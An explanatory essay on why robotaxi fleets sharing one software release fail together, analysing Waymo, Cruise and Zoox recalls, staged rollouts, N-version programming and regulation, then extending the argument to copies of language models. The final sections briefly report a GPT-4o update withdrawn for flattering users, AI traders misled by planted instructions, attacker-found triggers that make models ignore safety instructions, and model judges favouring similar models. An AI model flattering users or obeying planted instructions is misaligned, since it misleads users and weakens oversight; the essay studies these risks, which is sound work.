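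Waymo drives 2.9 million miles a week, or about 150 million a year. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause between one and two deaths over the distance Waymo drives in a year. If Waymo's cars prevented 85% of those deaths, they would save about 1.4 lives a year, though Waymo's record is too short to show that they do. A simultaneous failure that killed 14 people once a decade would cancel that benefit.

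None of the recalled defects has done anything close to that. The clustered freeway entries and the towed-truck collisions injured nobody. So for crashes, Waymo's average is a strong reason to prefer its cars to human drivers despite the shared software. A bigger fleet would weaken this argument only if the harm from a simultaneous failure grew faster than the fleet, because the number of lives saved grows with the fleet too.

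However, crash statistics leave out much of the harm from simultaneous failures. A robotaxi can wait at a dark traffic light or block an ambulance without hitting anything, so a fleet could have an excellent crash rate on a day when it blocks a city's fire crews. Waymo's comparison measures crashes, so it doesn't answer San Francisco's complaints about the blackout.

The average also applies only to the kind of driving it was measured on. Waymo drove the 56.7 million miles before it opened California's freeways to its robotaxis in November 2025. A good record on city streets is weak evidence that someone repairing a freeway at night is safe, and even a good freeway average wouldn't show whether several cars might enter the same work zone. The people who benefit from fewer crashes overall may not be the ones exposed to the clustered failures.

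### How human drivers fail together

Human drivers' crashes aren't independent either. In October 2023, fog mixed with smoke from marsh fires settled over Interstate 55 in Louisiana, and 158 vehicles crashed in a series of pile-ups that killed at least seven people. On a holiday night, many drivers are drunk at the same time. Conditions like these sharply raise the model's *p* for many human drivers at once.

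Human drivers also copy one another. Five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin in January 2026 had human drivers. Several people followed Waymo's cars into the closed road by the San Francisco on-ramp in 2024. A driver who sees others go ahead may take it as evidence that the way is clear.

Comparing robotaxis on their worst day with human drivers on an average day would be unfair. A human benchmark that covers a whole year includes foggy mornings and holiday nights, so the robotaxi record should include blackouts and floods.

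People react to the same fog in different ways, though. Some slow down early, others leave the road, and a few never set out. These differences can be harmful, since a slow car in fog may be hit by a faster one, but they make it unlikely that every driver will make the same mistake. Bad habits also spread slowly among people. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars start pulling away from stopped school buses, but no overnight change could make 3,000 experienced drivers in several cities do the same.

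Decades of crashes have shown the dangers of fog and alcohol. A new software flaw has no such history, and the company may not know what triggers it until the cars encounter those conditions.

### What past miles show about a new release

A company might also argue that tens of millions of safe miles show that its next release will be safe. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a failure hasn't happened in *n* independent miles, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per mile. This is because, at that rate, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* miles would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%.

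Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

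In less than two years, Waymo's fleet could now drive the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. But the calculation assumes that the software stays the same, and Waymo replaces its releases much more often than that. Its cars widely used the release with the school bus flaw for about eight weeks. At the fleet's pace then, that was roughly 16 million miles, or about 6% of the required distance. Even if the cars had driven those miles without a failure, the rule of three would not have ruled out a rate of about one failure every five million miles.

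Cruise had a similar problem in 2022, when it reported one crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. The count includes turns "performed prior to the updated software release", but the recalled release dated only from 13 May, three weeks before the crash. Cruise doesn't say how many of the turns were made with that release. Turns on older software are good evidence about the recalled release only if the relevant behaviour hadn't changed.

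Miles driven on earlier software still provide some evidence about a new release, because the release usually keeps much of the previous one. An update that adds a street to the map shouldn't require 275 million miles of new driving. But engineers can't measure how much of the old evidence still applies by counting the lines of code they changed. Waymo's feature for keeping out of the way of buses existed before the August 2025 release and became dangerous when the prediction software around it changed.

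The rule of three also sets the upper limit on the failure rate too low when failures come in clusters, because it assumes every mile is an independent test. A thousand cars driving through San Francisco on a day without a blackout add thousands of miles to the record but only one day of evidence about blackouts.

The risk of a failure that would stop most of a city's robotaxis at once is better measured per year of service than per mile. After three years without such a failure, the upper limit on its rate under the rule of three is still one a year, and putting more cars on the same streets doesn't lower that limit. Operating in more cities gives a company more outages and storms to learn from, but not more independent tests of a network or software service that all the cities share.

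## How a fleet-wide defect can be caught, contained or prevented

Engineers test a new release in simulation before it carries passengers, often by replaying recordings of real drives with the new software in control. But if the new software brakes earlier or steers differently, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would behave, because they were reacting to what the car originally did. The simulator then has to generate their behaviour. If its simulated drivers always finish pulling out of a driveway, it will never expose a flaw like the one behind Zoox's driveway collision.

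### Tests before release

A regression test repeats a situation that earlier releases handled well, to check that the new release still does. Engineers typically add a test after each incident, so the tests cover past failures and any others the engineers thought to imagine. An obvious test, which checks only that the car stops for a school bus, would have missed the flaw in Waymo's August 2025 release, because the error came after the stop.

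Nobody can list every set of conditions that might trigger a defect. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene, such as whether it is dark or whether there is a kerb, give more than a million combinations, and Waymo's collision with the pole in the alley required four particular conditions at once. A computer can generate scenes at random, but they may not include a rare trigger.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) gives an example from a much smaller program. Students wrote software for a hypothetical anti-missile system, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. One program passed even though its programmer had typed the wrong variable in a line of code. That mistake then caused 1,297 failures in a million further tests. At that rate, 200 random tests would miss the fault about 77% of the time.

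Simulation is more useful once engineers know what to look for. Two days after its driveway collision, Zoox knew that the problem arose only above 40 mph.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company installs a software release on a few vehicles first, then on the rest in steps. This limits the harm from a new flaw, but the company can catch the flaw in the first stage only if it causes trouble in those vehicles.

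Suppose a flaw causes *r* failures per vehicle-day (one vehicle in service for one day). The chance of at least one failure in *V* vehicle-days is 1 − e^(−*rV*), which reaches 95% when *V* is about 3/*r*. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, a 5% rollout stage has 200 cars.

| One failure per | Vehicle-days needed | Days with 200 cars | Failures a week if all 4,000 cars had the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vehicle-days | 3,000 | 15 | 28 |
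| 10,000 vehicle-days | 30,000 | 150 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 vehicle-days | 300,000 | 1,500 | 0.28 |

Waymo's school bus defect caused at least 13 known incidents in 56 days among 3,067 cars, or about one per 13,000 vehicle-days. At that rate, an initial release to 5% of the fleet would have had to run for more than eight months to have a 95% chance of at least one incident. Waymo dated the release 20 August and deployed it widely in mid-September. If 5% of the fleet had run it for the 26 days in between, the chance of no incident would have been about 74%.

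A company can learn faster by counting events milder than crashes, such as hard braking. Suppose each car normally brakes hard once every ten days. Over 15 days, 200 cars would brake hard about 300 times, give or take 17. A count of 360 would be a clear warning even if nobody had crashed. Cars still on the old release provide a comparison if they drive in the same cities on the same days.

If the new release corrects an existing defect, the other 95% of cars keep that defect while they wait. Suppose the old defect causes one failure per 10,000 vehicle-days. Withholding the correction from 3,800 cars for 15 days would allow about six failures. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the new release has a worse flaw, causing one failure per 1,000 vehicle-days, and that the company would need ten days to recognise and withdraw it. If all 4,000 cars received the release at once, the flaw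 would cause 40 failures if present, or an average of four given the 10% chance. Starting with 5% of cars would reduce that average to less than one, but the delay would allow about six failures from the old defect, so staging would be worse in this case.

If the old defect were ten times rarer, waiting would allow only about 0.6 failures, and staging would be clearly better. An interim remedy can also spare a company from choosing between leaving a known flaw in place and rushing a fix. Cruise, for example, banned unprotected left turns in 2022 and brought them back gradually after its update.

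A small rollout stage is a poor test of how cars behave in large numbers. If a new release made cars request remote assistance twice as often, staff could easily handle the requests from 200 cars, but not necessarily from 4,000 during a blackout. A stage that runs in July, when most schools are closed, also won't reveal much about how cars behave around school buses.

A staged release finds rare flaws sooner in a larger fleet. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency forecast of between 700,000 and three million robotaxis in major cities by 2035. A company with 100,000 of them could find the rarest flaw in the table with a 5% stage in 60 days rather than four years. If it skipped that stage, the flaw would cause one failure a day across the fleet.

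### Monitoring and limits on driving

After a rollout, a company's fastest source for finding failures is its cars' own records, but a software defect can make those records wrong too. If the software fails to recognise that a school bus's lights are flashing, it may record an ordinary drive past a parked bus. Cameras on the buses don't depend on the car's software, which is why Austin's footage was so useful.

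Police in California are now another independent source of reports. They can send a company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its cars commits a moving violation, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Officers will see only a small share of violations, but a handful of similar notices from different streets could expose a shared defect.

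Companies can act on an incident before they formally decide there is a defect. In Waymo's spring freeway case, its Safety Board reviewed the issue on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall on 8 June, according to Self Driving Cars 360. Waymo had restricted freeway driving almost three weeks earlier. An urgent software fix takes longer than a restriction and can introduce a new flaw, especially if engineers shorten the testing. This is part of Koopman's concern about Waymo's quick fixes.

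Limits work best when the company can apply them using the map or the car's own controls, as Zoox did with fast roads and Cruise did with left turns. Floods and police officers directing traffic are harder cases because the company can't know exactly where they will be.

California's rules also let city officials restrict where robotaxis go. From 1 July 2026, companies seeking or amending a deployment permit must certify that they can direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic message, according to the California DMV. This lets fire dispatchers, for example, keep cars away from a fire without knowing what is wrong with the software.

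An order to leave doesn't help when a car has stopped and can't continue. For those cars, the rules require companies to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds and have staff who can move the car or let an emergency worker move it. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. To meet the new standard in a similar emergency, a company would need far more staff than on a normal day, or cars that need much less help.

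### Writing the software more than once

Even with these measures, every car still has the same flaw. Running different software in different cars would prevent that, if the programs had different flaws.

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification. A single machine runs the versions side by side and uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, and each fails once in 1,000 cases, two particular versions will fail together once in a million cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the technique to 1978.

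Knight and Leveson's experiment tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs without discussing them with each other. The researchers ran each program on the same million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily. Six programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases. The most experienced real-time programmer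 in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper concludes only that diversity may help less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

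The paper's data are fairly encouraging for fleets. When one randomly chosen program failed on an input, a second one also failed about 2% of the time. That is more than 30 times the rate expected if failures were independent, but identical copies would have failed together every time.

### Why hard situations defeat different programs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors never speak to one another. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of *θ* over the inputs that occur in use. The chance that two such programs fail together is the average of *θ*², which equals:

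(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is almost never true.

For example, suppose no program fails in 99% of road situations, and one program in ten fails in each of the remaining 1%. A program then fails in 0.1% of all situations. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million situations. Instead, they fail together once in 10,000, because their failures are concentrated in the same 1% of situations.

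Eckhardt and Lee calculated a case in which a majority vote among five programs would be reliable enough if failures were independent, but 17 programs were actually needed. Voting can even make failure more likely. If an input makes 60% of programs fail, a majority vote among three fails about 65% of the time, and a vote among five about 68%.

The recalls suggest that some road situations cause similar errors in software that companies wrote separately. Cruise's software mispredicted the motion of an articulated bus's rear section, and Waymo's mispredicted the motion of a towed pickup truck. Cruise's and Zoox's cars both lost track of a person on the ground.

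Testing can make the remaining failures in different companies' software more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. For example, if every company tests against the same published list of past crashes, each will remove the flaws on that list, and the remaining flaws will tend to be ones nobody thought of.

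### Two driving stacks in one fleet

A robotaxi company could put one driving stack (a complete set of driving software) in half its cars and a separately written one in the rest. In the earlier example of 4,000 cars, there was a 1% chance that a defect existed, and it would cause four failures a day if it did. With two stacks, each with the same chance of its own defect, the average number of daily failures would stay the same, but a defect in one stack would cause only two failures a day. The variance in daily failures would fall from 0.20 to 0.12.

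A company that ran two software stacks, each on half its fleet, would also have about twice as many flaws to find. Suppose a flaw would cause one failure every five days if the whole fleet had it, and a fix takes 25 days from the first failure. With one stack, the flaw would cause about six failures, the first and then five more before the fix. With two stacks, each flaw would cause about three and a half failures because only half the fleet would have it, but there would be two flaws, so the total would be about seven. If splitting the engineers between the stacks doubled the repair time, the total would be about 12.

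With two software stacks, each would also collect only half the miles, so a flaw in either would take twice as long to appear. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can show that two versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need. A company could therefore pay for a second stack without ever learning how much protection it provides.

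Vehicles with different hardware can still share a defect. Two of Waymo's recalls, over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, covered both generations of its system, which presumably share much of their driving software. Even vehicles with separately written driving software could rely on the same maps, remote assistance and mobile network, so a blackout might stop them all together.

Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code reports renewed experiments with the idea. For robotaxis, though, writing the code is only part of the cost, because each version still needs its own testing and driving record.

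A small independent check seems more worthwhile than a second full software stack. Knight and Leveson thought duplicate software would most likely be used for a system's most critical functions. Zoox's separate impact detector performs one such function.

It is hard to decide what a robotaxi should do when the two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg, Sweden, that responded to disagreement by turning the signals red, and an Airbus A310 control that disconnected so that backup procedures could take over. A robotaxi that stops in its lane at every disagreement could block an ambulance. Independent checks are therefore most useful when staying still is clearly safer, such as when a person may be under the car.

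### What regulators can do

NHTSA doesn't approve a new release before a company installs it. Its investigations, recalls and recall queries mostly come after something has gone wrong.

Before deployment, California requires a company to drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, first with a safety driver and then without one. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles. Cruise estimated that its pull-over flaw could cause a dangerous collision once every 10 million miles or more. Testing over 50,000 miles can't reliably reveal a flaw that rare, so the safety case has to address such flaws.

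The company then needs approval to drive in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or more than 15 mph faster. The California DMV doesn't list a new software release among these changes, so a company may be able to replace the driving software in every car overnight without approval.

California's DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a human in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can request a hearing, which must be held within 21 days, but the restriction applies in the meantime. The DMV used this power to ban Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states the same day, a spokesperson told Kelety (2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

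A targeted restriction is useful for a shared defect because it can cover every affected car without removing those driving safely elsewhere. Regulators may also act sooner when they have an option between a full suspension and doing nothing. California's new reports on miles driven, stranded cars and hard braking could help too, particularly if companies broke the figures down by software release.

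International rules are moving towards monitoring after release. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need audited safety management for the system's whole life, and their virtual tests will have to meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). They will also have to monitor their vehicles continuously on the road and report on the vehicles' performance.

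UN officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The United States voted for them under a 1998 agreement that doesn't oblige countries to recognise one another's approvals, and the vote doesn't by itself change American law. Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include many European countries, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks.

UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to track the software on their vehicles and assess whether an update affects anything regulators have approved. The European Union applies it to new cars. It was less settled how updates should work under the new UN rules for driverless vehicles. A May 2026 working document listed by GlobalAutoRegs still had "system updates and thresholds" among its topics. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*,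 the global motoring federation FIA called the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

### Whether recalls suit software

Congress and NHTSA designed the recall system for parts in cars that customers own, and it fits robotaxi software badly. Waymo filed its gate recall months after the last car had received the fix, so the filing led to no repairs. The recall also didn't cover the similar collisions that happened after the fix.

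Recalls also depend heavily on the manufacturer's account. Waymo left the cause field blank in its flood recall, as it had in several earlier ones. Zoox's hard-braking report described only half the collisions that NHTSA counted. A regulator with access to the driving data can check such claims, but the public usually can't.

Waymo has said it is open to discussing how recalls should work for software that changes, but Koopman complained that the company filed too late for the freeway fixes. NHTSA has used recalls partly to inform the public, as it did after Cruise's left-turn crash.

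The best argument for keeping software recalls is that they make defects public. Without the recall reports, few people outside Zoox would know about its 62 lane-line crossings, and Waymo might never have explained that its own update had caused cars to drive away from school buses. A recall also commits the company to a dated remedy that NHTSA can check against later incidents. The school bus query was possible because Waymo had said what it had fixed and when.

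California's rules may discourage early disclosure, however. The state's DMV can immediately suspend cars that are under an open recall of their driving system. Waymo's November recall over closed lanes covers its whole fleet and has no final remedy, so the DMV could apparently have stopped every Waymo car in the state, but it restricted only freeway driving. If the DMV routinely suspended every recalled car, companies would have a strong reason to finish a fix before disclosing a defect.

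Requiring companies to file a report when they start an urgent safety fix would address much of Koopman's complaint, especially if filing didn't put the whole service at risk. The first report could be short, as Part 573 already allows. A later one could state, for each software release before and after the fix, how often vehicles encountered the conditions that trigger the defect and how often they failed. Those numbers would make Waymo's school bus and freeway recalls much easier to judge.

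## What the recalls suggest about other AI systems deployed as copies

The robotaxi recalls suggest a more general argument about AI systems that run as many copies:

1. Copies of one model have the same flaws.
2. Many copies are in use at the same time.
3. Some triggers reach many copies together.
4. Failures can therefore come in clusters that an average error rate doesn't show.

The conclusion follows from the premises for the same reason that failures vary more in a fleet with a shared defect. It's less clear that the premises hold outside driving, and the premise about triggers is the most doubtful.

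Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training, which are the same in every copy. Copies don't always give the same answer, because the software usually picks each word partly at random, so a flaw often makes a mistake more likely rather than certain. If a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time and 1,000 copies are asked it, about 300 will get it wrong, give or take 14. The randomness makes a single copy's answer hard to predict but has little effect on the total number of wrong answers.

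According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people. Waymo can compare the incidents it notices across its fleet. But a flaw in one of these models could produce a wrong dose in a hospital's notes and a wrong credit decision at a bank, and nobody would have both records to compare.

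### The CrowdStrike outage

An update sent to every copy can itself trigger a failure. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration update to its software on Windows computers. Although no AI model was at fault, the update caused what CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) calls "a widespread outage".

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, GeekWire reported. The damage was disproportionate because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. Airlines were still recovering the next day.

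CrowdStrike introduced the flaw in February, five months before the outage, with a new kind of template for detecting attacks. The template didn't provide the number of inputs that another part of the software expected, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*. The mismatch caused no outage until the July update exposed it on millions of computers at once.

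A robotaxi company can usually send out a correction the same way it sent out the flaw, but CrowdStrike's customers had to start each crashed computer in safe mode and delete the faulty file. Staff had to do this by hand unless an administrator could automate it, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows installations were online again. CrowdStrike added a check on the inputs and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

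A staged rollout would probably have spared most of the computers, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. A bad change to a language model may be much harder to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. The update caused no crashes, and each user saw only their own conversations.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Several companies can also have the same flaw because they all rely on one supplier's system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) examines what happens when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that has no variety. The paper shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shared failure of that kind.

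In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank separately, the second firm gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. When the first firm has used the algorithm, the second can therefore make a better hire with its own independent ranking, even if that ranking is slightly less accurate.

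Suppose two firms are hiring from three applicants, worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Under one standard model of imperfect rankings (the Mallows model), if each firm relied on its own staff, who put the best applicant first 57% of the time, the firms would gain an average of 6.21 each. If both used the same algorithm, which puts the best applicant first 60% of the time, they would average 6.18 each. Neither would want to switch back alone, because its average would fall to 6.14.

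Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, no matter how accurate the firms' own staff are, some algorithm has this effect. The theorem doesn't show that the loss is large, and in this example it is about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

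A small overall loss can fall heavily on a few people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.1% of good applicants. If they use identical software and the same criteria, all three will reject the same 10%, which is 100 times as many.

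Their experiments only partly support the idea that shared components cause this. Models trained for different tasks on the same people's records generally failed more of the same people than models trained on separate records from the same source. The average error rates were nearly identical, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

The results for shared models were mixed, so building many products on one model doesn't always make their failures more alike. In tasks involving photographs of faces, models that the researchers adapted from one large image model had fewer failures in common than models they trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the large model's broader training data kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

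### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from different companies may give only limited protection, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

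Models from the same company agreed more, as expected. But more accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a question may have one tempting wrong answer that would also mislead most people. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models whose writing had the most similar patterns averaged about 0.17, and the least similar pairs about 0.09.

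These figures are much less dramatic than Kim's 60%, but the correction also removes mistakes that nearly all models make. Removing them makes sense for finding out which models resemble each other. But for someone who relies on several models to catch one another's errors, a mistake they all make is the worst kind, whatever its cause.

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of answers from 39 others and found that the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. One judge from the Qwen family of models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. The judges still favored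 similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the same happens in long documents or computer code.

More recent studies disagree about how much a second company's model helps:

- Among leading models acting as judges, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). The correlation between leading models and smaller, openly available ones was only 0.07.
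- In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of just 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of less accurate models averaged 0.90.
- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77.

Spiro's figure is partly a result of his method. He subtracts what happened from each forecast, so an unpredictable event makes all three models wrong in the same direction. He also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT's release and found no clear effect, but his test was too small to rule one out.

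The differences between the studies suggest that how independent two models' errors are depends on the task as well as the pair of models. A company that wants a second model as a safeguard would have to measure how often both models make the same errors on its own kind of work.

Even then, comparing models two at a time can be misleading. Three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, might never all be wrong together, or might all be wrong on a quarter of questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, about 2.5 times the number predicted from the correlations between pairs. However, a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model, and a few such mistakes among the 17 would change the result considerably.

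Differences between models still help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 AI-written programs. The programs shared many failures, but voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the share would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap overstates the unfairness.

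The simulation also produced evidence in favour of shared models. Firms made their best hires using the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who were hired were more likely to get jobs they wanted, because firms competed for the same people.

### When many copies get the same bad information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what happens when a trigger does reach many copies together. They first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that simply followed the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If *N* traders' remaining responses each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, the variance of their average is:

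(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. For these models, the second term was 0.010 and the variance of a single model was 0.021, so averaging any number of similar models would remove at most about half the variance. The correlation was higher for more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them.

The researchers then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the copies had good information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the market grew.

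In another test, every copy also received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error now rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market. Using the same model, which had been an advantage when the information was accurate, became a danger when it was false, as the premise about shared triggers would predict.

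But the comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would follow planted instructions. It used only three runs per condition. A real market would also contain people who could profit by betting against the copies. The researchers gave every copy the same false information, so the results show what such a trigger could do but not how often one occurs.

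### Where the comparison with robotaxis fails

A robotaxi fleet usually runs one or a few software versions, but many versions of many language models are in use at once. Some customers stay on an old version for months after a new one appears. A flaw in one version therefore affects only part of the market, unless other models have it too.

Copies of a language model also receive more varied inputs than cars in a robotaxi fleet. The cars all do the same job, but one copy of a model may be summarising a contract while another writes a recipe. Each copy works with its own user's instructions and documents, so a phrase that misleads one may never reach another. These differences should make copies less likely to fail at the same time. They matter less when thousands of businesses buy the same customer-service product, with the same built-in instructions, and their customers all ask about the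 same event on the same morning.

Most triggers on the road appear by accident, like the tow truck that pulled a pickup at an odd angle through Phoenix. With language models, people also search for triggers on purpose. Suppose that one input in a billion makes a model ignore its safety instructions. Ordinary users might rarely encounter it, but an attacker who finds it can send it to every copy within reach. In the probability model for robotaxis, *p* was the chance of meeting a trigger in a day, and an attacker can push that chance close to 1. Average error rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to this risk.

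Switching to another model may not stop the attack. Companies often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable flaws can pass to every model trained this way.

The remedy depends on who controls the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all users, much as Waymo updates its cars. It can also block a known attack everywhere at once. But if the company has published the weights, it can't take them back. It can release a corrected version, but people may keep running the old one, and an attacker has a good reason to.

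Language models also appear to have no equivalent of the Part 573 report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious ones. Both duties apply only after an incident, whereas a carmaker must report a safety defect even if it has hurt nobody. The EU law also includes a duty to correct, withdraw or recall non-compliant "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many hiring tools, but that duty doesn't apply yet.

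Applying the car recall rules directly to other AI systems would be difficult. A Part 573 report counts vehicles, but a company starts and stops copies of a model as demand changes, so the number of requests to the flawed version would be a more useful measure than the number of copies. Defects are also harder to define. A car that drives into a flood has clearly malfunctioned, but language models make some factual mistakes every day, and most are harmless. A reporting rule would need to be limited to flaws that could cause serious harm or that someone could trigger at will.

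### Copies that influence one another

In most of the robotaxi cases, the cars shared a defect but failed independently. The second Waymo car in Phoenix would have hit the towed pickup even if the first had not been there. Language models, however, can work as agents that carry out tasks over many steps and may exchange messages, so one copy's mistake can become another copy's input.

The number of failures depends partly on how much the copies communicate. If each copy that fails causes *R* others to fail on average, and *R* is below 1, one initial failure produces about 1/(1 − *R*) failures in total. That is two failures if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the failure can spread through most of the group. Systems don't have to be identical for failures to spread this way, but a message that misleads one copy is likely to mislead others with the same weights.

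Investigators could tell the two kinds of failure apart by giving fresh copies the original task without any messages from the others. If the fresh copies fail as often as the copies in the group did, the shared flaw is enough to explain the failures. If they rarely fail, the messages probably mattered, and cutting off communication between copies should prevent most of the failures. Cutting off communication would not help with a flaw like the one in Waymo's school bus software.
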